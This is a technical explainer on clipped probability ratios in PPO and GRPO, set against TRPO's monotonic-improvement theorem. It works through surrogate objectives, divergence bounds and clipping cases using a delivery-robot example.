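# Clipped probability ratios in PPO and GRPO, and why they carry no clean guarantee of improvement

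## What does a policy update try to improve, and why is that hard to measure?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), and engineers have since used it on simulated robots, video games and large language models. PPO adjusts a neural network in many small steps, and a rule called clipping limits how much credit a step can earn by making an action more or less likely. Its designers wanted the reliability of an older, more laborious method, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). Schulman, Levine and colleagues built TRPO around a theorem that certain updates cannot make the program worse, which they presented in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015).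 A later variant of PPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), uses the same clipping to train language models. Both the theorem and the clipping concern a quantity that a training program cannot measure during an update.

### States, rewards and advantages

A reinforcement-learning problem has states (the situations the learner can be in), actions, and a reward, a number that follows each action. A policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state; in PPO the rule is a neural network. Later rewards count less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The return of a policy, written J, is the expected total of these discounted rewards, and the goal of training is to raise it.

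For example, a delivery robot starts every trip at a fork. If it takes the street, it earns 1 point and the trip ends. If it enters the tunnel, it earns nothing at first. It can then drive slowly for 4 points or fast for none, and the trip ends either way. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The old policy, which produced the training samples, takes the street with probability 0.9 and the tunnel with probability 0.1. In the tunnel, it drives slowly half the time.

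The value of a state is the expected discounted reward from that state on under the policy. The tunnel has value 0.5 × 4 = 2. At the fork, entering the tunnel is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and taking the street is worth 1. The fork therefore has value 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 1.08. Every trip starts at the fork, so J is also 1.08.

The advantage of an action, written A, is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Entering the tunnel has an advantage of 1.8 − 1.08 = +0.72, and taking the street has −0.08. Inside the tunnel, driving slowly has +2 and driving fast has −2. In any state, the advantages weighted by the policy's own probabilities average to zero (at the fork, 0.1 × 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.08 = 0).

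The same terms apply to language models. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state as the old text with that token added to the end.

### An exact formula, and why it arrives too late

How much does the return change when a new policy replaces the old one? Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact answer, the performance difference identity. In the notation of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, it reads:

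J(π_new) − J(π_old) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A_old(s, a), over states s from d_new and actions a from π_new

Here π is a policy and d is its state-visit distribution, or how often the policy reaches each state. A visit at step t has weight γᵗ, multiplied by 1 − γ so that the weights sum to one. The 1/(1 − γ) in front of the formula undoes that scaling. The formula averages the *old* policy's advantages over the *new* policy's states and actions.

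On average, the advantage of an action equals its reward, plus γ times the old value of the next state, minus the old value of the present state. The proof discounts these terms and adds them up along a run of the new policy. The old value of every state after the first then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the total discounted reward of the run minus the old value of the starting state, and the average of that difference is J(π_new) − J(π_old).

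Suppose that after an update, the robot picks the street and the tunnel with equal probability, but once in the tunnel it drives slowly only a quarter of the time. Using advantages measured under the old policy, the new policy's choices at the fork average 0.5 × 0.72 − 0.5 × 0.08 = +0.32, and its choices in the tunnel average 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1. The robot enters the tunnel on half its trips, one step after the start, so with a discount of 0.9 per step the tunnel has weight 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The return therefore changes by 0.32 + 0.45 × (−1) = −0.13, from 1.08 to 0.95.

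If the new policy's average advantage is zero or better in every state, including the tunnel, the identity guarantees that the return won't fall. But Schulman and colleagues point out in the TRPO paper that with estimated advantages and approximate optimization, this average will typically be negative in some states. A neural network also uses the same weights in all states, so a change that improves the policy at the fork can make it worse in the tunnel.

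Whether such damage matters depends on how often the new policy reaches the states where it occurs. We can't measure this directly from the old data, which came from a policy that went into the tunnel one time in ten. Sampling the new policy's state visits requires running that policy, but each gradient step during the update produces another candidate, and testing each one would take a fresh batch of trips.

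### The surrogate objective

The usual way out is to make two replacements in the identity. The first swaps the new policy's state visits for the old policy's. The second deals with the actions, and it is exact. For any state,

Σ π_new(a|s) · A_old(s, a) = Σ π_old(a|s) · r(s, a) · A_old(s, a), with r(s, a) = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

where the sums run over actions. The number r is the probability ratio, and it equals 1 for every action before the update begins. If the new policy makes an action twice as likely, each old sample of that action counts double. This works as long as the old policy gives some probability to every action that the new policy might take.

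Together the replacements give the surrogate objective:

L(π_new) = J(π_old) + 1/(1 − γ) × the average of r(s, a) · A_old(s, a), over states s from d_old and actions a from π_old

A batch of old samples is enough to estimate this average for any candidate policy. In PPO, Schulman and colleagues drop the constants, which do not affect the best choice of policy, and average r times an estimated advantage over the batch. The ratio in this surrogate only partly corrects for using old data. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that it corrects the actions at each visited state, while the states still follow the old policy.

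In principle, one can correct the states as well. The old policy entered the tunnel with probability 0.1 and the new one does so with probability 0.5, so weighting each old tunnel visit by 5 gives the right frequency. In general, the correct weight for a sample is the product of the ratios of all actions up to and including the current one. PPO keeps only the current action's ratio because, as Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, the full weights compound over time and the variance of the estimate becomes huge. For example, a hundred steps with a ratio of 1.1 each multiply to nearly 14,000.

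The surrogate is still a good approximation near the old policy. At the old policy, every r is 1, the average advantage is zero, and L equals J. Kakade and Langford showed that the gradients of L and J are also equal there. They match because the error comes from multiplying the change in state visits by the new policy's average advantage in those states. Both factors are zero at the old policy. After a small step both are small, so their product is much smaller than either.

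If the robot's policy moves a fraction x of the way from the old probabilities to the new ones, in both states at once, the surrogate rises by 0.23x, while the true return changes by 0.23x − 0.36x². Kakade and Langford's algorithm makes updates of this kind, mixing a little of a new policy into the old one.

| Fraction of the way, x | Change in the surrogate | Change in the true return |
|---|---|---|
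| 0.1 | +0.023 | +0.019 |
| 0.25 | +0.058 | +0.035 |
| 0.5 | +0.115 | +0.025 |
| 0.75 | +0.173 | −0.030 |
| 1 | +0.230 | −0.130 |

The surrogate and the true gain agree well for small x. The true gain then peaks at about x = 0.32 and falls to zero by x = 0.64, while the surrogate keeps rising in a straight line. Matching the true gain's value and gradient therefore guarantees that a small enough step helps, but doesn't determine how small it must be. A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be reliable. The TRPO theorem bounds the surrogate's error in terms of the distance between the old and new policies.

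### Measuring how far a policy has moved

That calls for a definition of distance. The total variation distance (TV) between two probability distributions p and q is half the summed absolute difference:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

The total variation distance between p and q runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of outcomes.

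The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

It is zero when p and q are the same. Unlike TV, it depends on the order of the two, and it has no upper limit: if q gives probability zero to something that p can produce, KL(p‖q) is infinite. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(p, q) ≤ √( KL(p‖q) / 2 )

A small KL divergence therefore means a small TV. Achiam and colleagues use this version of the bound, while the TRPO paper uses a looser one, TV² ≤ KL.

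Neither measure mentions the probability ratio, but TV has a direct link to it. In any state, the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions is

Σ π_old(a|s) · | π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s) − 1 | = Σ | π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s) | = 2 · TV

because the factor π_old cancels the denominator. Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse*, prove this and average it over the old policy's state visits. They need the same condition as before, that the new policy takes no action which the old one never takes. The result is handy in practice. PPO computes r for every sample anyway, and half the mean of |r − 1| over a batch estimates the average TV between the policies.

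Here is the calculation for one state with three actions.

| Action | Old probability | New probability | r | Old probability × \|r − 1\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The last column sums to 0.2, so the average of |r − 1| is 0.2. Computing TV from its definition gives ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, which is half that average, as expected. The KL divergence from old to new is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.047. By Pinsker's inequality, TV can therefore be at most 0.154, and the actual value of 0.1 is within that bound.

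In this table, the plain average of r is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as before the update. The average is 1 for any two policies that meet the condition above, so it doesn't show whether the policy has changed. The third action has lost half its probability although TV is only 0.1, because a rare action can have an extreme ratio without adding much to TV. If the new policy instead moves all of the third action's probability to the first, so that the probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, TV rises to 0.2 and the KL divergence from old to new becomes infinite.

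### Several epochs on one batch

Ordinary policy gradient methods take one gradient step per batch, then collect new samples. The probability ratio r hardly matters in this case because it equals 1 at the moment of the step, where the surrogate's gradient is the true gradient of the return, apart from estimation errors.

The drawback is that reward signals are so noisy that a usable estimate often takes a great many samples, each of which comes from running the policy in a simulator or on a physical machine. Queeney and colleagues name this as the main weakness of methods that need fresh data for each update. PPO gets more out of each batch by making several passes over it, called epochs, and taking many gradient steps per epoch, each on a small portion of the data. In the default settings that Queeney and colleagues used for simulated robots, a batch held 2,048 samples, and PPO went through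 it for 10 epochs of 32 steps each, or 320 gradient steps in total. Only the first step is sure to have r = 1 throughout. From the second step on, the network differs from the one that collected the data, and r measures the difference. When the last epoch ends, the current network becomes the old policy for the next batch, and every ratio returns to 1.

Döring and colleagues describe such a cycle as one correct gradient step followed by surrogate steps whose bias can grow as the policy moves away from its starting point. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) argues that each further epoch weakens the lower bound on improvement, until the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

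Maximizing the plain surrogate without limiting how far the policy moves can make the policy much worse. Schulman and colleagues tried this over several epochs in the original PPO experiments, using seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39. It was negative because of one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, where training left the policy much worse than the random one it started from.

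## What does the TRPO theorem guarantee, and how much of it does TRPO keep?

Since maximizing the surrogate without a limit can ruin a policy, we need to know how large a step is safe. Kakade and Langford gave a first answer in 2002, for an algorithm they called conservative policy iteration. In each round, a separate procedure looks for a policy π′ whose actions have large advantages in the states that the old policy visits. The algorithm then mixes a little of π′ into the old policy:

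π_new = (1 − x) · π_old + x · π′

With probability x the new policy takes its action from π′, and otherwise it acts as before. In each state, the actions of π′ have some average advantage, measured under the old policy. Let B(π′) be the largest absolute value of that average in any state. The bound, in the simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give in the TRPO paper, is

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 2γ · B(π′) / (1 − γ)² · x²

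The surrogate's gain is proportional to x and the loss term to x², so if π′ improves the surrogate at all, the gain outweighs the loss when x is small enough. The formula gives how small x must be.

For the delivery robot, let π′ be the full update from before. Its average advantage is furthest from zero in the tunnel, where it is −1, so B(π′) = 1. With γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees a change in return of at least 0.23x − 180x². The true change is 0.23x − 0.36x², so the bound is correct but extremely loose. The guaranteed gain peaks at x = 0.0006, whereas the true gain peaks at x = 0.32.

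The full algorithm estimates the average advantage of π′ from samples, stops if the estimate is too small, and otherwise picks x from the bound. Kakade and Langford proved that, with high probability, every update raises the return, measured from starting states that the designer chooses. They also showed that the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/τ² rounds. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and R, the largest possible reward, and τ is how far π′ may fall short of the best available choice on that scale. If τ is a tenth of R, the limit is 7,200 rounds.

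Mixtures are awkward for neural networks because after a hundred updates the policy is a mixture of 101 policies, and the program has to keep all of them. Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2019), in *Deep Conservative Policy Iteration*, reported that researchers had rarely implemented the algorithm, and never with neural networks. They built a neural version for tasks with discrete actions and tested it on balancing a pole on a cart.

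### The theorem and its proof

Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any pair of policies, whether or not one is a mixture containing the other. They replaced the mixing weight with TV_max, the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state:

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 4γ · A_max / (1 − γ)² · TV_max²

Their main proof runs the two policies side by side and asks how often they disagree.

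1. Write Ā(s) for the average of the old policy's advantages in state s when the new policy picks the action. The true change in return adds up γᵗ · Ā over the states that the new policy reaches at each step t. The surrogate adds up the same quantity over the states that the old policy reaches, so its error comes entirely from the difference in states.

2. Let both policies draw their actions using the same random numbers. One can arrange the draws so that the two actions differ with a probability equal to the TV between the policies in that state. In the earlier example with three actions, where the TV was 0.1, the draws differ only when the old policy picks the third action and the new one picks the first, which happens a tenth of the time. This technique is called coupling. In every state, the coupled policies disagree with probability at most TV_max.

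3. The old policy's advantages average to zero over its own actions. Ā(s) is therefore the average difference between the advantage of the new policy's action and that of the old policy's action. The difference is zero when the actions agree, and otherwise it is at most 2 · A_max. It follows that Ā(s) is never further from zero than 2 · A_max · TV_max.

4. Until their first disagreement, the two runs pass through the same states, and their contributions cancel. The probability of at least one disagreement before step t is at most 1 − (1 − TV_max)ᵗ. After a disagreement the runs may be in different states, but by the previous step their values of Ā differ by at most 4 · A_max · TV_max.

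5. Multiplying this difference by its probability bounds the error at step t. Adding up the errors with weights γᵗ gives a total of at most 4γ · A_max · TV_max² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − TV_max))). Replacing the second factor in the denominator with the smaller number 1 − γ gives the theorem.

The distance is squared because the surrogate is wrong only if the policies disagree at least twice, once to bring the new policy to a different state and again in that state. The robot's error of 0.36x² arises the same way. The new policy makes 0.4x more trips into the tunnel, loses x points on each by driving worse, and the discount multiplies the result by 0.9.

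Since TV² ≤ KL, the theorem also holds with a KL divergence:

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · KL_max, with C = 4γ · A_max / (1 − γ)²

where KL_max is the largest value of KL(π_old‖π_new) in any state. Pinsker's inequality would allow half this constant. The result remains a standard reference point: *JKO-GRPO* (2026), which concerns the training of robot controllers, restates the KL bound as background.

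### Why maximizing the bound is safe

Call the right-hand side of the KL bound M(π). It has two properties:

- **Below:** M(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy π. This is the theorem.
- **Touching:** M(π_old) = J(π_old). At the old policy, the surrogate equals the return and the KL divergence is zero.

Now choose π_new to maximize M. Then

J(π_new) ≥ M(π_new) ≥ M(π_old) = J(π_old)

The first inequality holds because M lies below J. The second holds because the old policy was one of the candidates, so the maximum of M can't be lower than its value at that policy. The equality holds because M and J are equal at the old policy. Repeating the procedure with each new policy gives monotonic improvement. Statisticians call this a minorise-maximise argument, and it also underlies the expectation-maximization algorithm. We don't need to find the exact maximum, because any policy with M(π) ≥ M(π_old) also has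 J(π) ≥ J(π_old).

Both properties are necessary. The plain surrogate equals the return at the old policy but can exceed it elsewhere, so the robot's full update raised the surrogate while lowering the return. A function that never exceeds the return but is 1 point below it at the old policy also gives no guarantee, because an update could raise the function by half a point while lowering the return by half a point.

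The argument also assumes that we know every advantage exactly and can find the largest KL divergence over all states, which is realistic for a small problem whose states fit in a table. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) describes this as a general gap, because practitioners train large networks while the guarantees behind the standard algorithms cover only tabular or nearly tabular problems. It proposes new versions of policy iteration to close the gap.

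### The size of the constant

Schulman and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their experiments. The constant is then

C = 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² × A_max = 39,600 × A_max

With this discount, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. One factor of 100 comes from errors adding up over those steps. The other comes from the chance that the two policies have already chosen different actions, which grows with each step.

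Suppose an update shifts 1% of the probability in every state. The penalty in the TV form of the theorem is then 39,600 × 0.01² = 3.96 times A_max. At best, the update moves this probability from an action with advantage −A_max to one with advantage +A_max in every state, and the surrogate gains 0.02 × A_max per step, or 2 × A_max in total. This is less than the penalty, so the theorem doesn't guarantee improvement even for this ideal update. By the same calculation, it gives no guarantee for any update with TV_max above about 0.005.

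The robot's discount of 0.9 makes the constant much smaller, but the theorem's bound is still far too conservative. The largest advantage is 2, and moving a fraction x of the way gives TV_max = 0.4x, so the guaranteed change in return is 0.23x − 115x².

| Fraction of the way, x | Change guaranteed by the theorem | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | at least +0.0001 | +0.0002 |
| 0.01 | at least −0.009 | +0.002 |
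| 0.1 | at least −1.13 | +0.019 |
| 0.32 | at least −11.7 | +0.037 |

The last guarantee is worthless, since the robot's return started at only 1.08 and can never fall below zero. The theorem has to cover the worst possible environment, where any unfamiliar state might be disastrous and the damage might last. Most environments are much less dangerous. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge in the TRPO paper that steps based on the theorem's constant would be very small, and their practical algorithm does not use it.

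### What practical TRPO changes

TRPO replaces the penalty with a constraint. It maximizes the surrogate over all policies whose KL divergence from the old policy is at most δ, a number the user sets. Lowering the penalty coefficient would also allow larger steps, but Schulman and colleagues explain in the PPO paper that no single coefficient works well across problems, or even throughout one run. The TRPO experiments support this. A method with a fixed coefficient did well on two easier tasks, but even at its best setting, simulated robots never learned to hop or walk forward with it. TRPO solved all four tasks with δ = 0.01.

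TRPO constrains the mean KL divergence over the states in the batch, whereas the theorem requires the maximum over all states. Enforcing the maximum would take a separate constraint for every state. The mean can stay small even when the policy changes greatly in a few states. If one visited state in a thousand has a KL divergence of 10 and the policy stays the same elsewhere, the mean is only 0.01. Schulman and colleagues could test the maximum only on the pole-balancing problem. Training there was somewhat slower but otherwise similar, though this is weak evidence for larger tasks. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cites later experiments in which TRPO stayed within its limit on the mean but exceeded the theory's limit on the maximum.

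TRPO also estimates the advantages from samples, while the theorem assumes they are known. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) shows that if the estimates in a state may be wrong by up to c, a valid bound needs an additional penalty of 2c times the TV in that state. Poor estimates therefore justify only smaller steps, but TRPO uses the same δ however accurate they are.

Sampling error is a serious problem in practice. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid with TRPO and compared the surrogate with the true reward along the direction of each update. The two agreed fairly well early in training. Later, with the usual 2,000 or so samples per update, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With several orders of magnitude more samples, the surrogate matched the true reward much more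 closely. This suggests much of the mismatch came from estimating the surrogate on too little data, rather than from its use of the old policy's states. The original TRPO experiments used far larger batches, with 50,000 simulation steps per update for a swimming robot and a million for hopping and walking.

### How TRPO computes a step

Even the constrained problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so TRPO approximates it near the old policy. It treats the surrogate as a straight line, with gradient g. The mean KL divergence is zero at the old policy and so is its gradient, which makes a quadratic function the simplest useful approximation. If Δ is the change in the network's weights, the problem becomes

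maximize gᵀΔ subject to ½ · ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

where H, the Fisher information matrix, describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The solution is

Δ = √( 2δ / (gᵀH⁻¹g) ) · H⁻¹g

Multiplying by H⁻¹ shortens the step in directions where small changes to the weights alter the policy a lot.

The matrix H has one row and one column per weight, so for the 33,500-weight network that Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari games, it has more than a billion entries. TRPO avoids storing H by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. Ten rounds were enough, and by running them on a tenth of the data, Schulman and colleagues kept the total computation close to that of one ordinary gradient.

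Because both approximations can be wrong, TRPO finishes with a line search. It tries the full step first and computes the actual surrogate and mean KL divergence on the batch. If the surrogate has not improved or the divergence exceeds δ, it shortens the step and tries again. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that caused a catastrophic loss of performance.

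*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) points out that the solution to TRPO's approximate problem always lies on the edge of the trust region, because the approximate objective is linear and has no peak. TRPO therefore tries the largest step the constraint allows, whereas following the theorem would mean taking very small steps. Nothing in training ensures that the surrogate's gain exceeds the theorem's penalty.

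Wang and colleagues suspect that TRPO succeeds because it gives more training to its value network, a second network that predicts the value of each state and is used to estimate advantages. TRPO trains this network in a separate loop, with between 5 and 80 gradient steps per batch in the default settings of four popular libraries. The plain policy gradient method usually takes one step per batch. When they increased only the number of value network steps, the plain method matched or beat PPO on standard simulated robot tasks. These results weaken the case that TRPO works well because it approximates the theorem, though they don't contradict the theorem itself.

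### How much can a TRPO step lose?

TRPO's use of a mean divergence was at first only a practical shortcut. Achiam and colleagues later gave it a theoretical basis by proving a bound with the average TV over the old policy's states:

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × the average of Ā(s) − 2γ · B(π_new) / (1 − γ)² × the average TV

Both averages are over states drawn from d_old. B(π_new) is the largest absolute value of Ā(s) across all states, so it is usually much smaller than A_max.

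The proof has two steps. Achiam and colleagues first show that the TV between the two state-visit distributions is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average TV between the policies. A changed action can alter which states are visited for the rest of the run. They then bound the surrogate's error by multiplying the difference in state visits by the largest possible Ā. The TRPO theorem follows as a special case, because B(π_new) is at most 2 · A_max · TV_max by step 3 of the coupling proof, and the average TV is at most TV_max.

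We can estimate the average TV from a batch, but B(π_new) is harder to estimate because it still involves a maximum over all states, including those the batch missed. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) tightened the bound by replacing 2 · B(π_new) with the gap between the highest and lowest Ā(s). If the new policy's advantage is the same in every state, the gap is zero and the penalty vanishes, as it should, because it then doesn't matter which states the policy visits.

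From their bound, Achiam and colleagues derived a limit on the damage that one trust-region step can do. The old policy satisfies the constraint, and its average advantage is zero. The best policy within the trust region therefore has an average advantage of at least zero, which leaves only the penalty. By Pinsker's inequality, a mean KL divergence of at most δ keeps the average TV below √(δ/2). Their Proposition 1 follows:

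J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ −√(2δ) · γ · B(π_new) / (1 − γ)²

The right-hand side is never positive. So the proposition limits how much the return can *fall*, and doesn't promise that it will rise. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is

√0.02 × 0.99 / 0.01² × B(π_new) ≈ 1,400 × B(π_new)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 100, and the limit is informative only if B(π_new) is below about 0.07. If the average advantage in even one state is further from zero than that, the permitted loss exceeds the whole range of possible returns. Making δ 100 times smaller makes the limit only ten times tighter, because the limit depends on the square root of δ.

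Achiam and colleagues state the proposition for an exact solution with true advantages, but the proof requires only that the new policy's average advantage is not negative and its mean KL divergence is at most δ. TRPO's line search tests both conditions on the batch, so the linear and quadratic approximations do not weaken the guarantee, and the only remaining gap is sampling error. The result holds even though Achiam and colleagues measure KL(π_new‖π_old) and TRPO measures KL(π_old‖π_new), because Pinsker's inequality applies in both directions. Achiam's earlier note proves the same limit for TRPO's version.

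With a small change to the robot's task, a TRPO step can lower the return even when the advantages are exact. Suppose the network has one adjustable weight, x, which changes the probabilities at the fork and in the tunnel together. If the mean KL divergence over the old policy's visits is limited to δ = 0.01, x can reach about 0.12. In the original task, this step is more than a hundred times longer than the one the theorem would give, and it raises the return by about 0.02.

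Now suppose the street gives 1.5 points instead of 1, so that the tunnel is only slightly better. The surrogate rises by 0.03x, while the true return changes by 0.03x − 0.36x². TRPO again goes to x = 0.12, since the surrogate is still rising there. This step raises the surrogate by about 0.004 but lowers the true return by about 0.002. The line search accepts it because the surrogate has improved and the divergence is within the limit.

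The shared weight causes this loss. If the robot could adjust its behaviour in each state separately, maximizing the surrogate would improve its driving in the tunnel as well as its choice at the fork. No state would then have a negative average advantage, so by the performance difference identity the return could not fall. This argument does not apply to a neural network, because its weights are shared across states.

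TRPO therefore no longer guarantees monotonic improvement. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" claims only that the algorithm *tends* to improve monotonically, with little tuning. But TRPO does keep an explicit limit on how far the policy moves. Before accepting an update, the line search measures the mean KL divergence on the batch and rejects any step that pushes it above δ, however much the surrogate would gain.

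## How does PPO's clipped objective treat each sample?

Enforcing TRPO's limit takes conjugate gradients and a line search for every update. Schulman and colleagues add in the PPO paper that TRPO is incompatible with networks that contain random noise, and with a single network that serves as both policy and value network. PPO has no constraint. It changes the objective instead, so that ordinary gradient steps are enough. Each sample in the batch contributes

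min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

and PPO maximizes the average of these terms. Here r is the probability ratio of the sampled action and A is its estimated advantage. The clip function leaves r alone inside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and replaces it with the nearer end of the range outside. Schulman and colleagues suggest a clip width ε of 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2. The quantity r · A is the sample's term in the plain surrogate.

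### Six cases

With ε = 0.2 and advantages of +1 and −1, the terms are as follows.

| A | r | r · A | clip(r) · A | Minimum | Effect of the sample on the next gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | makes the action more likely |
| +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | makes the action more likely |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
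| −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | makes the action less likely |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | makes the action less likely |

A sample's gradient is zero only when the policy has already made a good action more than 20% more likely or a bad one more than 20% less likely. In the other four cases, the gradient is the same as in the plain surrogate. It equals r · A times the gradient of the action's log-probability, so if a bad action has become four times as likely, r · A is four times as large as it was at the start.

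A sample with zero gradient does not contribute to the update, and the objective does not push its ratio back towards 1. Gradients from other samples can move the ratio further from 1, because the same network weights determine every sample's ratio.

The delivery robot shows how the cases combine. If its policy moves a fraction x of the way, the ratio for entering the tunnel is 1 + 4x, which reaches 1.2 at x = 0.05. Beyond that point, raising this ratio no longer increases the objective. The worse driving inside the tunnel still counts in full, because the ratio is falling for the good action (driving slowly) and rising for the bad one (driving fast). The clipped objective therefore peaks at x = 0.05, where the true return is up by about 0.011, and then falls. At x = 1 it is 0.06 below its starting value, whereas the plain surrogate is up by 0.23.

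### What the minimum adds

If the objective used clip(r) · A alone, it would be flat on both sides of the clipping range, including the side where the policy has got worse. Suppose updates for other samples have lowered a good action's ratio to r = 0.7. Its term would stay at 0.8 · A, with no gradient to restore the lost probability. Taking the minimum selects the unclipped term, 0.7 · A, which keeps the gradient.

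For the robot, all four ratios lie outside the range once x passes 0.45. Suppose one oversized step took the policy to x = 0.8, where the return is lower than before the update. Without the minimum, the objective would be flat there, so no later step on that batch could bring the return back up. With the minimum, the tunnel samples still have a gradient, which moves the policy back towards smaller x.

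Wang, He and colleagues (2019) state in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO clips a sample only if its ratio is outside the range *and* r · A is at least as high as it was at r = 1. They also trained a version without the minimum on six simulated robot tasks, and it failed on all of them. Far more of its samples had left the range in the unfavourable direction than with standard PPO, which supports their explanation that ratios get stuck there when the minimum is missing.

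Schulman and colleagues gave a different reason for taking the minimum. A minimum can't exceed either of its arguments, so the clipped objective is a lower bound on the plain surrogate for the same batch. This does not by itself make it a lower bound on the return.

### A cap on each sample's credit

Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, simplifies the formula to

min( r · A, A + ε · |A| )

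Multiplying A into the clip function turns clip(r) · A into r · A restricted to the interval from A − ε|A| to A + ε|A|. The lower limit can only raise the value, and the minimum discards anything higher than r · A, so the objective reduces to the smaller of r · A and A + ε|A|. OpenAI's teaching guide, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, uses the same cap, written as (1 + ε) · A for positive advantages and (1 − ε) · A for negative ones.

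In this form, each sample's value starts at A and can rise by at most ε · |A|, but there is no matching limit on how far it can fall. With ε = 0.2 and A = −1, the value can rise only to −0.8, but at r = 10 it falls to −10.

Liu points out that for one sample with a known positive advantage, every ratio from 1 + ε upwards maximizes the term, so the cap alone doesn't determine where the ratio should end up. With A = +1 and ε = 0.2, ratios of 1.2 and 50 both score 1.2. For a negative advantage, every ratio from 0 to 1 − ε maximizes the term.

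Noisy advantages change this. Suppose the same action in the same state sometimes gets a positive estimate and sometimes a negative one, because the rewards that follow vary. Write A⁺ for the average of the estimates with the negative ones set to zero, and A⁻ for the average with the positive ones set to zero. Liu shows that the expected term is

min(r, 1 + ε) · A⁺ + max(r, 1 − ε) · A⁻

As the ratio r rises above 1 + ε, the positive part stays flat while the negative part keeps getting worse, and as r falls below 1 − ε, the positive part keeps shrinking with no further change in the negative part. The best ratio therefore lies within [1 − ε, 1 + ε]. For example, if ε = 0.2 and the estimate is +3 half the time and −1 half the time, the expected term is 1.0 at r = 1, 1.2 at r = 1.2, and 0.8 at r = 2.

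The optimal ratio is 1 + ε when the average advantage is positive and 1 − ε when it is negative. The size of the average doesn't matter, so an action that is barely better than average gets the same target ratio as one that is far better. If the average advantage is exactly zero, all ratios from 1 − ε to 1 + ε are equally good.

This result requires several estimates for the same state and action. A robot with continuous actions will almost never produce the same pair twice in a batch, so the restraint has to come from similar samples, which affect the ratio through the shared network. The result also assumes that each ratio can change independently, although the action probabilities in a state must sum to 1.

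### Adding a constant to the advantages

Adding a constant c to every advantage in a state raises the plain surrogate for that state by c, whatever the new policy is, because r averages 1. The best policy therefore stays the same. Liu shows that this isn't true of the clipped objective.

At the robot's fork, considered on its own, the advantages are +0.72 for the tunnel and −0.08 for the street, and the old policy enters the tunnel with probability 0.1. As the tunnel probability rises, the tunnel samples increase the clipped objective until that probability reaches 0.12. The street samples keep increasing the objective until the tunnel probability reaches 0.28, because the street has a negative advantage and is becoming less likely. Every tunnel probability from 0.28 to 1 therefore maximizes the objective. At these probabilities the tunnel's ratio is at least 2.8, far outside the clipping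 range, even though its own samples stopped increasing the objective at a ratio of 1.2.

Adding 0.1 to both advantages makes them 0.82 and 0.02. The street's advantage is now positive, so making the street less likely lowers the objective. The tunnel samples still reach their cap when the tunnel's probability is 0.12, but raising it further now lowers the objective because the street becomes less likely. The only optimal tunnel probability is therefore 0.12.

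Liu uses the term "leaky clipping" for cases where the optimal ratios fall outside the clipping range, and attributes them to the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. In Liu's example, with noisy advantages and a small KL penalty, the optimal ratios are inside the range at first, but shifting all advantages up or down by 0.2 pushes some of them out.

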